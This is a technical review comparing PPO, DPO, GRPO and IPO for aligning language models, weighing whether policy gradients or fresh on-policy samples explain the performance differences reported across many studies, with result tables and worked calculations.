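Most comparisons of PPO and DPO have no known reward function. Researchers train a model with each method and compare scores on tests of mathematics or code, or win rates against a fixed alternative. DPO did better in 2023, but PPO won several comparisons in 2024, some on the same datasets.

### The results that put DPO ahead

Besides their sentiment experiment, Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model, to summarise Reddit posts, using human comparisons collected by Stiennon and colleagues. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with ones people had written. When the models always chose the most probable next token, DPO's summaries won 61% of comparisons and PPO's won 57%. When the models sampled more randomly, PPO's win rate could fall as low as the base model's, while DPO's fell less. On news articles,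 which neither model had been trained to summarise, DPO won 36% of comparisons and PPO won 26%.

The head-to-head result was less clear. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 54% of the time when its prompt mentioned conciseness, but only 47% of the time when it didn't, so the wording of the prompt changed the winner. But Rafailov and colleagues had barely tuned DPO, so these results may understate how well it can perform.

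For dialogue, the DPO paper used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH-RLHF), which has about 170,000 conversations, each ending in two replies and a human choice between them. The researchers tried a publicly released PPO model but found no prompt or sampling temperature at which it beat the base version of Pythia-2.8B. They therefore used best-of-128 as a rough stand-in for PPO, and DPO matched or beat it.

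A PPO model that can't beat an untrained one is evidence that the training run failed, not that PPO is limited. Best-of-128 is a stronger baseline, but it doesn't use policy gradients, so DPO's success against it can't show that they are inefficient. The reward model is more likely what limited best-of-128, since taking more than 128 samples brought no further improvement.

### Three changes that rescued PPO on code

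Xu and colleagues asked why PPO did poorly in academic comparisons even though ChatGPT's developers had used it successfully. They ran a standard version of PPO with batches of 64 responses, then added three changes one after another.

| Training | Dialogue reward | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
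| Standard PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| + advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| + large batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

The dialogue scores come from a reward model that was not used in training. APPS and CodeContests are collections of programming problems, and the percentages are the share of problems the model solved within 5 attempts (APPS) or 1,000 attempts (CodeContests). The policy was Llama 2 7B for dialogue and CodeLlama 34B for code.

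Standard PPO more than halved the model's success rate on introductory problems. PPO with all three changes raised it well above the supervised model's level. Every version was rewarded according to tests run on each program, so reward-model error can't explain the difference. Someone who had tried only standard PPO could have concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model worse at programming.

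Advantage normalisation rescales the advantages in each batch to have mean zero and standard deviation one. Suppose a correct program earns 10, an incorrect one earns 0, and one program in ten is correct. If the value network wrongly predicts a reward of 3 for every program, the raw advantages are 7 and −3. Their average over the batch is −2, so the update pushes down too hard on the probability of the programs the policy currently writes. After normalisation the advantages are 3 and −0.33, the same as if the network had correctly predicted 1. Normalisation also keeps updates at a similar size when the spread of rewards changes during training.

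Increasing the batch size from 64 to 512 responses makes the gradient less noisy, especially when success is rare. If 1% of sampled programs pass their tests, the chance that a batch contains no correct program falls from 53% to less than 1%.

The third change slowly updates the reference model as a running average of the policy's past parameters. Like the resets that Huang and colleagues analysed, this removes the fixed limit on the policy's total drift, so PPO no longer has the same objective as DPO. The first two changes don't alter the objective, and they were enough for PPO to outperform the supervised model.

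Xu and colleagues describe the larger batch as the most beneficial change, but advantage normalisation added more on all three code measures in the table. On introductory problems, it added 20.1 points, compared with 4.2 for the larger batch. The researchers added the changes in sequence, so each one's contribution may depend on the order.

### How DPO fared in the same experiments

The three changes made little difference on dialogue. Even without them, standard PPO scored 0.706, compared with 0.611 for DPO. Iterative DPO scored 0.678. It repeatedly generates new responses, has a reward model rank them and trains on the resulting pairs. The lack of these three changes probably doesn't fully explain the public PPO model's poor performance on the same dataset.

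PPO beat DPO by a modest margin in direct comparisons. On 100 prompts, GPT-4 preferred PPO's response 42 times and DPO's 30 times, with 28 ties. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five. Human raters also favoured PPO, by 45% to 29%. An October 2026 review by Zeng and colleagues still uses the GPT-4 figures as evidence for reinforcement learning's greater potential, though 100 prompts and a 2023 model are limited support for that claim.

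In the main comparison on CodeContests, each model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and could submit ten of those that passed the example tests in the problem statement. PPO solved 22.4% of the problems, the supervised model 15.2%, iterative DPO 3.2% and DPO none. The DPO model had started to write meaningless snippets of code.

A score of zero means that training collapsed, so it is a poor guide to DPO's potential, just as the broken public model was a poor guide to PPO's. The data also differed, with DPO learning from correct and incorrect solutions in the dataset and PPO learning from its own programs. PPO made 16 passes through the problems, while DPO made only one because it was already getting worse. On APPS, iterative DPO did not improve on the supervised model at any size. PPO improved on it with 13 and 34 billion parameters but not with 7 billion, where PPO solved 29.4% of introductory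 problems and the supervised model solved 30.0%.

Xu and colleagues also gave the two methods unequal attention. For DPO, they searched over batch sizes and checked three values of $\beta$, but they report only one learning rate. For PPO, they made three changes to the algorithm. A further experiment on safety training suggests that DPO can gain a lot from similar care. With its loss unchanged, DPO's rate of safe responses rose from 55.4% to 71.8% when it started from a model fine-tuned on safe responses from the same dataset. Removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe or both were safe raised the rate to 95.8%, though removing the safe pairs made the model less helpful. PPO reached 99.5% without any of this preparation.

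### Tuning both methods on the same data

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* is a fairer test. Its researchers searched over settings for both methods and started both from Tülu 2 13B, an open model based on Llama 2. They trained DPO directly on the preference pairs. For PPO, they trained a reward model on the same pairs and took the prompts from them too. The scores below are averages of results on factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction-following.

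| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO beat DPO on all five datasets, but by only 0.7 points on average. The choice of data mattered far more, with DPO's average score ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets. Replacing PPO's 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised the average from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly because of better results in mathematics.

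The gap between PPO and DPO varied widely by skill and dataset. PPO led by 2.9 points on coding and trailed by 2.5 on truthfulness. Its 2.3-point lead on safety came entirely from Chatbot Arena, whose volunteers often preferred toxic responses. Training on that data hurt safety under both methods, but PPO's score was 12 points higher than DPO's. On the other four datasets, PPO was slightly behind on safety overall.

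*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of the field, cites this work as showing that DPO can match PPO when the preference data is good. The table doesn't support that, since UltraFeedback was the best dataset and PPO's lead on it tied for the largest. The review also contrasts an 8% gain from better data with a 2.5% gain from PPO. Each figure is the largest gain of its kind, but they were measured on different skills, so their ratio means little. The conclusion that data matters more is still sound.

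The experiments also show that tuning advice doesn't transfer easily. Like Xu and colleagues, the researchers normalised advantages, but they got their best results with batches of 64. Generating responses to 512 prompts at a time at first severely destabilised training, because the value network didn't learn fast enough. After they fixed this, training ran five times faster, but the average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1. Each update still used 64 responses, so the larger batch made the responses staler without making the gradient less noisy.

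### Simpler policy gradients

*Back to Basics* tested whether PPO's complications are useful. PPO's $\lambda$ setting controls how much it relies on the value network's predictions instead of the reward a response actually received. At $\lambda=1$ it uses the actual reward, which is noisier but free of the value network's errors. In a dialogue experiment with Llama 7B, the reward rose steadily as $\lambda$ increased from 0 to 1, so PPO did best at the noisiest setting.

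Rafailov and colleagues had suspected that the optimiser was hampered by noisy policy gradients and by the difficulty of training a value network. In this experiment noise was the lesser problem, probably because a fine-tuned language model already concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens at each step. The value network did more harm than good, but a policy gradient doesn't need one. Clipping, which affected less than 5% of the loss on average, could also be removed without damage.

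The researchers then compared complete methods by their win rates, as judged by GPT-4. RAFT, in the table below, samples several responses, keeps the one with the highest reward and trains the model to imitate it.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, leave-one-out, 4 samples | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RAFT, 4 samples | 73.2% | 42.1% | 63.3% |
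| REINFORCE, leave-one-out, 2 samples | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RAFT, 2 samples | 72.1% | 37.7% | 58.4% |
| REINFORCE, moving-average baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

The results for PPO and DPO alone could support either side. PPO is 30 points behind DPO on dialogue with Llama but one point ahead on summaries, where Rafailov and colleagues had found it four points behind. However, the PPO model's dialogue responses averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 61 for leave-one-out with four samples and 104 for DPO. The model had evidently collapsed to very short answers, so this looks like another weak PPO baseline.

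Leave-one-out REINFORCE beat DPO in all three settings, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that policy gradients inherently produce worse models. It also beat RAFT by 0.8 to 9.9 points whenever the two used the same number of samples per prompt. The two methods share a reward model and sampling procedure, so this comparison nearly isolates the effect of the update rule. With a strong KL penalty, RAFT gained less reward and drifted further from the reference model than leave-one-out REINFORCE did.

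The comparison with DPO is less informative about causes, because leave-one-out also differed from DPO in using fresh samples and a separate reward model. Plain REINFORCE with one sample per prompt also had both, yet it beat DPO only on summaries.

### What the tuning costs

Needing a lot of tuning is a form of inefficiency for anyone who pays for the training runs. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, a PPO run took three days on 256 of Google's TPU chips, plus about ten hours to train the reward model, while a DPO run took nine hours. Generating responses accounted for more than 95% of PPO's training time. On similar hardware, a developer could try eight DPO settings in the time one PPO run takes.

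PPO can also fail in ways that are hard to foresee. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* reports that training for more than one pass through the prompts sometimes made the model collapse. With Llama 3 8B, PPO averaged 65.8 and DPO 64.1, but adding more mathematics and coding prompts to PPO's mixture lowered its score to 58.9. A similar change had lowered the Llama 2 version's score by only 0.4 points.

PPO can be more sensitive to tuning than DPO and still outperform it. When Xu and colleagues varied $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.2 on dialogue, PPO's reward ranged from 0.629 to 0.720, entirely above DPO's range of 0.597 to 0.611.

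DPO also has tuning problems. In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) used about 86,000 GPU-hours to train Phi-3 Medium with DPO and two of its variants over a grid of settings. The best runs of the three methods performed about equally well. But DPO's 75th-percentile run was much worse than its best, and many DPO runs never improved on the supervised model. Ahrabian and colleagues criticise the common practice of comparing a new method's best run with a baseline at default settings, which can make almost any new method look like an improvement.

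### Comparisons on newer models

The results for GPT-J, Llama 2 and CodeLlama are now mainly of historical interest. More recent comparisons tend to use GRPO instead of PPO, and their results still conflict on whether reinforcement learning or direct preference learning performs better.

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes within one software framework and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At 1.5 billion parameters, one version of GRPO scored 58.0% and DPO scored 49.1%, but two other versions of GRPO scored 39.6% and 5.2%. If Li had tested only one of those two, DPO would have won. At half a billion parameters, DPO scored 34.0% and the best version of GRPO scored 32.5%.

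Using the same settings for every method removes some confounding factors, but it doesn't tune each method equally well, because a learning rate that works for one loss can ruin training with another. The choice of benchmark also matters. On harder problems from the MATH dataset, 1.5-billion-parameter models trained with five methods, including GRPO and DPO, scored within 0.54 points of one another. Li attributes much of the spread on GSM8K to whether models put their answers in the required format. Li didn't run reinforcement learning on the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models, so the experiment doesn't show whether GRPO keeps its lead in larger models.

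Policy-gradient methods are still improving, so a poor result for one of them doesn't necessarily mean the approach is worse. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaced the rule that limits how far each update can move the policy. With the same reward model, the new version increased the learned reward faster than GRPO and reached a higher final reward on both Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 4B. Other changes make little difference. In *AgentArk* (2026), PPO and GRPO trained against the same reward models and finished within 0.7 points of each other on every test, usually with PPO ahead.

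Two recent results favour the critics of reinforcement learning. In one, *Ultra-DPO* (2026) compared DPO with GRPO on HH-RLHF and found that DPO had the higher win rate at the same small KL divergence. As the models drifted further, GRPO's win rate continued to rise, while DPO's peaked and then fell, even though DPO kept getting better at predicting which response people preferred. The choice between them may therefore depend on how much drift is allowed. DPO showed the same early efficiency in the 2023 sentiment test, which did not use human preferences, although a better-tuned GRPO might close the gap.

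The other result concerns how sampling affects accuracy. In *Why Sample What You Can Enumerate?* (2026), a model had to choose tools for answering questions about genomics. There were few enough choices to train on all of them at once instead of sampling. This exact method reached 52.6% accuracy. GRPO, sampling six attempts per question, reached between 43.9% and 45.6% in four alternative configurations. DPO did worst, with 39.3% at best, and collapsed into using no tools at every $\beta$ tried. A modest search over settings didn't make up for the accuracy lost to sampling here. But most language tasks have far too many possible responses for the exact method.

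When reinforcement learning wins, the reason is often just as hard to identify. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) trained models to follow precise constraints that a program can check. GRPO consistently beat DPO when both used the same starting models, prompts and checking programs. However, the DPO preference pairs came from five other language models, while the GRPO models learned from their own attempts.

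Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, gave DPO a better chance by generating its pairs with the model they were about to train, Llama 3.1 8B. GRPO still won, by 58.1% to 53.7% on the Math500 test and by 75.2% to 53.2% on AlpacaEval, which measures how often GPT-4 prefers a model's answers to a baseline's. But a version of DPO trained on fresh responses throughout scored 58.7% and 83.1%, so matching GRPO's lead over ordinary DPO didn't require a policy gradient.

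## Experiments that keep the loss and change where responses come from

Researchers can separate the effect of fresh samples from that of the update rule by training two copies of a model with the same loss, one on a fixed dataset and the other on responses it generates as it trains. A difference in performance between the copies then can't come from replacing a policy gradient with another update rule.

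Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran a detailed experiment of this kind at Google DeepMind, reported in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They left out PPO because there is no clear way to train it on a fixed dataset. Instead, they used a relative of DPO that can train on either a fixed dataset or newly generated responses.

### The IPO loss

The loss is called identity preference optimisation (IPO). Let $h(y)=\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ measure how much more likely a response has become than it was under the reference model. IPO minimises

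$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(h(y_{\text{chosen}})-h(y_{\text{rejected}})-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

When a pair has only one label, DPO's loss always falls as the gap between the two responses widens. IPO's loss is lowest at a fixed gap, which is 5 when $\beta=0.1$, and rises if the gap grows further. If people choose the same response 88% of the time, the conflicting labels lower this gap to 3.8.

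With unlimited data and an unrestricted policy, IPO multiplies the reference probability of each response by a factor proportional to $\exp(w/\beta)$, where $w$ is the response's chance of beating one drawn from the training data. The target therefore depends on where the data come from, because an offline policy learns to beat a fixed dataset while an online policy learns to beat its own current output. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) introduced the online version in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* and proved that its solution is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that if two copies of that policy competed for the judge's preference, each under a KL penalty, neither could do better by switching to another policy.

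Changing the source of the responses also changes the optimum, which slightly complicates the experiment. DPO avoids this problem when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, because the RLHF optimum is then optimal for both offline and online DPO. For other preferences, *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO has a unique optimum for each sampling distribution, but usually no formula for it.

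### Fresh samples at the same KL divergence

Tang and colleagues used four public datasets of human comparisons: OpenAI's summarisation data, Anthropic's helpfulness data, Anthropic's harmlessness data, and Chatbot Arena. For each one, they trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model, treated its preferences as the truth, and used it to relabel every pair in the dataset.

The offline policy learned directly from the relabelled pairs. For the online policy, the researchers trained a smaller preference model on the same pairs and used it to judge pairs of new responses. The policies and the smaller preference models each had 770 million parameters. The golden model then compared each policy's responses with those of a fixed baseline policy.

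Both methods over-optimised as the KL divergence grew. But at a given divergence the online policy generally won more often, and its best win rate was higher on all four datasets. Its lead was larger on summarisation and helpfulness than on the other two.

Poor tuning of the offline method is an unlikely explanation. The researchers tried three learning rates, three values of $\beta$ and two training lengths for the offline method, but only one configuration for the online method. Earlier work had already tuned that configuration extensively on the summarisation task, though.

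Gao and colleagues' warning about comparing methods by KL divergence applies less here, because both policies minimise the same loss. The online policy's higher peak also doesn't depend on how one measures drift. The 2023 sentiment experiment gave the opposite impression, because the method that generated its own samples gained less reward per nat.

### The same data in a different order

In this comparison, the online policy had the advantages of fresh responses and a separately trained preference model to label them. To find out which of these mattered, Tang and colleagues saved every labelled pair that the online policy had trained on, then trained new policies on those pairs as an ordinary offline dataset.

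Replaying the pairs in their original order should reproduce the online run exactly, since the new policy starts from the same point and sees the same batches. It nearly did, and the training losses initially agreed to within about 0.1%. Losing even one or two batches, however, made the runs diverge sharply.

They then shuffled the pairs. The policy still saw the same prompts, responses and labels, but a response from late in the online run might now appear near the start. Even after a search over learning rates and $\beta$, training on the shuffled data did little better than training on the original offline dataset on most tasks. On those tasks, the online policy's lead can't come simply from a wider variety of responses or from the preference model's labels, because the shuffled data had both.

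The exception was Chatbot Arena, where the shuffled data came much closer to the online result, so having the right pairs may matter more than seeing them in the right order. Even there, collecting the dataset required running the online method first.

Shuffling the order slightly did no harm on any task. Performance stayed roughly constant with a little more shuffling, then fell when the shuffling was substantial. The responses evidently need to come from a recent version of the policy, but not necessarily the latest one.

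A likely reason is that early in training the policy rarely produces the responses that become common later. An update on two such responses changes their relative probability but has little control over what the policy generates. Sampling new pairs from the current policy applies the loss to responses it now produces.

### Better responses and better classifiers

Shuffling could also hurt performance by moving poor early responses to the end of training. If so, a dataset made entirely of good responses should help. Tang and colleagues sampled both responses in each pair from the final online policy, labelled the pairs with the golden model and trained a new policy on them offline for 20,000 steps. The new policy was only slightly better than the fine-tuned model it started from.

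In theory, IPO should have done better, but the theory assumes that the data can include any possible response, and the final online policy generates only a narrow range. The researchers also tried pairing responses from different stages of the online run. Drawing at least one response in each pair from the starting model helped most, while a large difference in quality between the two responses did not help by itself. So for offline training, a weaker model's responses can be more useful than a stronger model's if the weaker model is the one being trained.

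The preference model's greater accuracy at classifying pairs does not seem to explain the online policies' advantage either. A policy can classify a pair by choosing the response with the larger $h$ as the better one. The preference models classified 70% to 90% of their training pairs correctly, and offline policies 60% to 70%. Online policies stayed slightly below 50% on the same fixed datasets, yet wrote better responses than the offline policies. Among the offline runs, accuracy had little correlation with win rate, so an offline policy can keep improving at classification, its training task, without writing better responses.

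No policy classified its own responses significantly better than chance. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an optimal policy would rank its own responses correctly, so all of these policies were far from the optimum. The equivalence theorems assume exact optimisation, which limits what we can conclude from them about these policies. Every run also showed the likelihood displacement described earlier, in which the chosen responses in the dataset become less likely, and the effect was largest offline.

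### Other losses and larger policies

IPO raises the probability of the better response and lowers that of the other. To test whether the gap between online and offline training depends on this contrast, Tang and colleagues switched to best-of-2 training, which raises the log-probability of the better response and ignores the other. Online training still outperformed offline training, again except on Chatbot Arena, where offline training did as well or slightly better.

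With this loss, however, shuffled online data matched the online method, so the order of the data matters for IPO but not for plain imitation. This fits the idea that stale pairs are harmful when a loss lowers the probability of some responses, because that probability can shift to responses outside the data.

Online training still led when the policy was enlarged to 3 and 11 billion parameters and the preference model kept at its original size, although the gap shrank slowly as the policy grew. On two of the three tasks tested, training on the shuffled data also came much closer to the online result with larger policies. The order of the data may therefore matter less at larger scales, but an 11-billion-parameter policy is too small by current standards to settle the question.

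### When fresh samples make little difference

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, found that the benefit of on-policy responses depends on how far the policy has to move. They varied the age of the training responses by changing how many the policy generated before training on them, 64 at a time. With batches of 64, every update used responses from the current policy. With batches of 256, the fourth update used responses that were three updates old.

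They used response length as the true reward, which is easy to measure, and trained a reward model on comparisons based on it.

| Preferred response | Other conditions | Benefit of fresher responses under PPO |
|---|---|---|
| The shorter one | Data resemble the reference model's output | Faster learning and higher true reward |
| The one closer to average length | Data resemble the reference model's output | Little or none |
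| The shorter one | 95% of the data artificially truncated | Faster learning and higher true reward, with larger gaps in learned reward |

Very short responses were rare under the reference model, so the policy had to shift a lot of probability towards them. Responses of average length were already common, and old samples were good enough. REINFORCE and a method that imitates high-reward samples showed the same pattern.

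Real preferences seem to resemble the first case more than the second. Tajwar and colleagues note that human labellers often favour longer responses than a fine-tuned model usually writes. When they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark with simulated human preferences, fresher samples again led to a higher true reward. Their account might also explain the Chatbot Arena exception, but Tang and colleagues didn't measure how often their starting models produced good responses.

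Using a response more than once is less harmful than using an old one. PPO learned about as well with eight gradient steps on each batch as with one, probably because clipping limits the effect of responses once the policy has moved away from them. Imitation, which has no such safeguard, did better with a second step on each batch but worse with many.

### Reweighting old responses

If the trouble with offline data is that it came from the wrong distribution, one could try to correct for that without generating anything new. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, multiply each pair's DPO loss by

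$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{chosen}}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}}\mid x)}\times\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{rejected}}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}}\mid x)}$$

If the chosen response has become three times as likely and the rejected one a third as likely, the pair keeps a weight of 1. If both have become a tenth as likely, the weight falls to 0.01, because the current policy would rarely produce that pair. On average, this weighted loss equals the online DPO loss, as long as the reference model can produce every response the policy can and the labels would be the same.

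The equivalence to online DPO holds on average over unlimited data, so it is less reliable with a real dataset. Suppose that a policy produces only some of the reference model's responses, in their original proportions, and is 10 nats away from it. The reference model produces one of those responses about once in 22,000 samples, so most datasets would contain hardly any for a given prompt, and the few that did appear would have very large weights. Nguyen and colleagues therefore cap the weights, which makes training more stable but no longer exactly equivalent to online DPO.

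They tested the method on Llama 3.2 3B, using a reward model as the true reward for summaries. With a weak penalty ($\beta=0.01$), most of the other offline methods peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then got worse. The weighted version's win rate held steady or improved, and its drift levelled off at about 30 nats. On Anthropic's dialogue data, GPT-4 preferred the weighted version's responses to the dataset's chosen ones 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for ordinary DPO.

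The improvement may come from stopping early rather than from imitating fresh data. The average probability ratio fell during training, so the weights on the pairs gradually shrank and the policy stopped changing. Nguyen and colleagues didn't compare against an online method, so the experiment doesn't measure how much of the gap reweighting closes.

### Different updates on fresh samples

The experiments so far have mostly changed the data. In the Llama 3.1 8B experiment described earlier, Lanchantin and colleagues also compared two update rules, DPO and GRPO, on fresh samples. They trained the model on mathematics problems, where a program checked the answers, and on real user requests, where an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the responses.

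For DPO, they varied how often they copied the latest parameters to the model that generates responses. Doing this at every step is online training, never doing it is offline training, and they call anything in between semi-online. The same program or reward model labelled both the offline pairs and the fresh ones, so the online versions did not have the extra labelling model that complicated Tang and colleagues' main comparison.

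Lanchantin and colleagues trained models with GRPO, which uses the average reward of a group of responses as its baseline, only on samples from the current policy. The first three columns below show accuracy on mathematics tests, and the last two show how versions of GPT-4 judged responses to open-ended requests.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
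| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, copy updated every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – | – |
| DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, every 5 steps | – | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

On Math500, moving from offline to online DPO added 5.0 points, while online DPO and GRPO differed by only 0.6. The corresponding figures were 29.9 and 7.9 points on AlpacaEval, and 12.2 and 3.9 on Arena-Hard. On all three benchmarks, the source of the responses made at least three times as much difference as the update rule. GRPO scored lower than online DPO on AlpacaEval but higher on Arena-Hard, so neither rule was consistently better.

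If GRPO and online DPO finish close together, and both finish well ahead of offline DPO, most of GRPO's lead over offline DPO comes from fresh samples. This supports the setup explanation. In that case, the policy gradient did not hold GRPO back, but it wasn't the main reason for GRPO's success either. The comparison doesn't include a policy-gradient method trained offline, so it can't show whether fresh samples help every update rule equally.

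The small differences between online DPO and GRPO deserve little weight. The standard errors for each method are about 1.2 points on Math500 and about 5 points on AMC23. These errors reflect variation between 50 sampled answers to each problem but omit variation between repeated training runs, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Settings other than the sampling also differed. The KL coefficient for DPO was 0.1 on mathematics and 0.01 on open-ended requests, while for GRPO it was 0.001 on both. On mathematics, online and semi-online DPO periodically updated their reference model, while offline DPO and GRPO did not. Without these updates, online DPO was prone to collapse into very short answers. Fresh samples helped most on open-ended requests, where the comparison between offline and online DPO is also cleaner because the reference model stayed fixed and the listed training settings were the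 same.

Lanchantin and colleagues don't report how far each model drifted, so their results don't show reward per nat. They show only the quality of the final model, and only for one starting model.

### How fresh the samples need to be

The semi-online results fit Tang and colleagues' finding that mild shuffling is harmless. On mathematics, updating the copy every 100 steps worked as well as updating it every step. Open-ended requests needed more frequent updates, because an interval of 100 steps made training unstable with the settings used.

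Between updates, many machines can generate responses in parallel without waiting for the model being trained, which makes fresh samples faster to collect. GRPO and PPO can also train on responses from a slightly older version of the model, but PPO usually takes only a few steps before it needs new ones.

Another way to reduce computation is to generate responses only for useful prompts. In *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues estimate how strongly a pair of responses would change the current policy, and use this to choose prompts before generating most of the responses. They report a threefold reduction in computation with no loss of performance across 13 tasks, using Llama 3 8B and two smaller Qwen 3 models. They treat online training as the better method and the computation it requires as the remaining problem.

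### Why GRPO and online DPO behave alike

GRPO looks like a policy gradient and DPO looks like a classifier, but they often push a model in similar directions. In its usual form, GRPO gives response $i$ in a group the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{SD}(r)}$$

Suppose that two of eight answers to a mathematics problem are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Multiplying each answer's gradient by its advantage and averaging over all eight gives

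$$0.433\times\big(\text{average of }\nabla\log\pi\text{ over correct answers}-\text{average over wrong answers}\big)$$

This is the same as comparing each correct answer with each wrong one and averaging over the 12 pairs. DPO's gradient is also a sum of such comparisons. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that, with right-or-wrong rewards and no clipping, the two gradients differ only in the positive weight they give each pair. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives a similar pairwise form that includes clipping.

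GRPO gives all 12 pairs the same weight, while DPO gives less weight to pairs that the implicit rewards already rank correctly by a wide margin. Two losses that are "equivalent up to positive weights" can therefore still push the model in different overall directions. But Lanchantin and colleagues found that the difference mattered little on mathematics. Training DPO on every correct–wrong pair instead of one made no substantial difference, and neither did adding GRPO's loss to DPO's.

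The resemblance is weaker when rewards are graded. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) gives an example with four responses whose rewards are 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2. If the group contains only the first two, their advantages are 1 and −1, and GRPO pushes the second response down. If it contains all four, the second response has an advantage of about 0.4, and GRPO pushes it up. The gap between the first two responses' advantages also shrinks from 2.0 to about 0.9. DPO treats a pair the same way regardless of the other responses. This may partly explain why GRPO and online DPO differed more on open-ended requests than on mathematics, although their KL coefficients differed too.

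If GRPO works mainly by contrasting good answers with bad ones, it may not need large groups of responses. *It Takes Two*, as summarised in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), found that groups of two matched or beat groups of 16 on most reasoning benchmarks. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, however, GRPO scored 55.7% on Math500 with four responses per prompt, but 58.1% with eight and 57.6% with twelve.

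The answer may depend on whether one counts prompts or responses. If a model solves 10% of problems, a group of two responses contains both a right and a wrong answer 18% of the time, compared with 81% for a group of 16. But 16 responses could instead form eight groups of two, of which 1.4 on average would be useful because they contain both. Small groups therefore waste less than they appear to when the total number of responses is fixed.

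There is also a theoretical reason to expect similar results. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) considers training in which each round collects new comparisons and then fits all the comparisons so far. With exact optimisation, fitting them with the DPO loss gives the same policy as refitting a reward model and computing its optimal policy. This extends the familiar equivalence to data that the policy helps to choose. But the result assumes new judgements in every round, and most online training relies on a frozen reward model. Swamy and colleagues' objection that fresh samples add no information about human preferences still applies to that training.

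### Where the update rule still matters

Some updates work better than others on the same data. In Tajwar and colleagues' experiments, DPO beat simple imitation of the preferred response when good responses were rare under the reference model. Both methods learned from the same fixed pairs, so DPO did better because it also lowered the probability of the rejected response. Policy gradients do this too when a response has a negative advantage. The similar results for GRPO and online DPO may therefore hold only for methods that learn from bad responses as well as good ones.

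Online DPO also learned faster than PPO on the two tasks that rewarded short responses, and finished with a higher true reward. All the methods performed about equally well when average-length responses were best. Tajwar and colleagues think the contrast between two responses gives a less noisy signal, but caution that online DPO won't always beat PPO. Both methods trained on fresh samples, so the optimiser explanation remains possible. But these results come from small models and artificial rewards, and the gap was small or inconsistent on Lanchantin and colleagues' larger model.

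Calandriello and colleagues compared six online methods for training 770-million-parameter policies to summarise news articles, with the language model PaLM 2 as the judge. Online IPO won 61% of its comparisons with online DPO, so the choice of loss had some effect even between closely related methods. Nash-MD-PG, a policy-gradient method that learns from a preference model, won 48% against online DPO, which is a tie given the variation between runs.

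A plain policy gradient with an ordinary reward model won only 27% of the time against online DPO. But the researchers chose its checkpoint after 10,000 training steps, by comparing it with the fine-tuned model. For the other methods, they searched through up to 30,000 steps for the checkpoint that did best against the chosen policy-gradient model. The result is therefore a poor guide to how well the method could do. Nash-MD-PG also uses a policy gradient and did much better, so it is hard to blame policy gradients in general.

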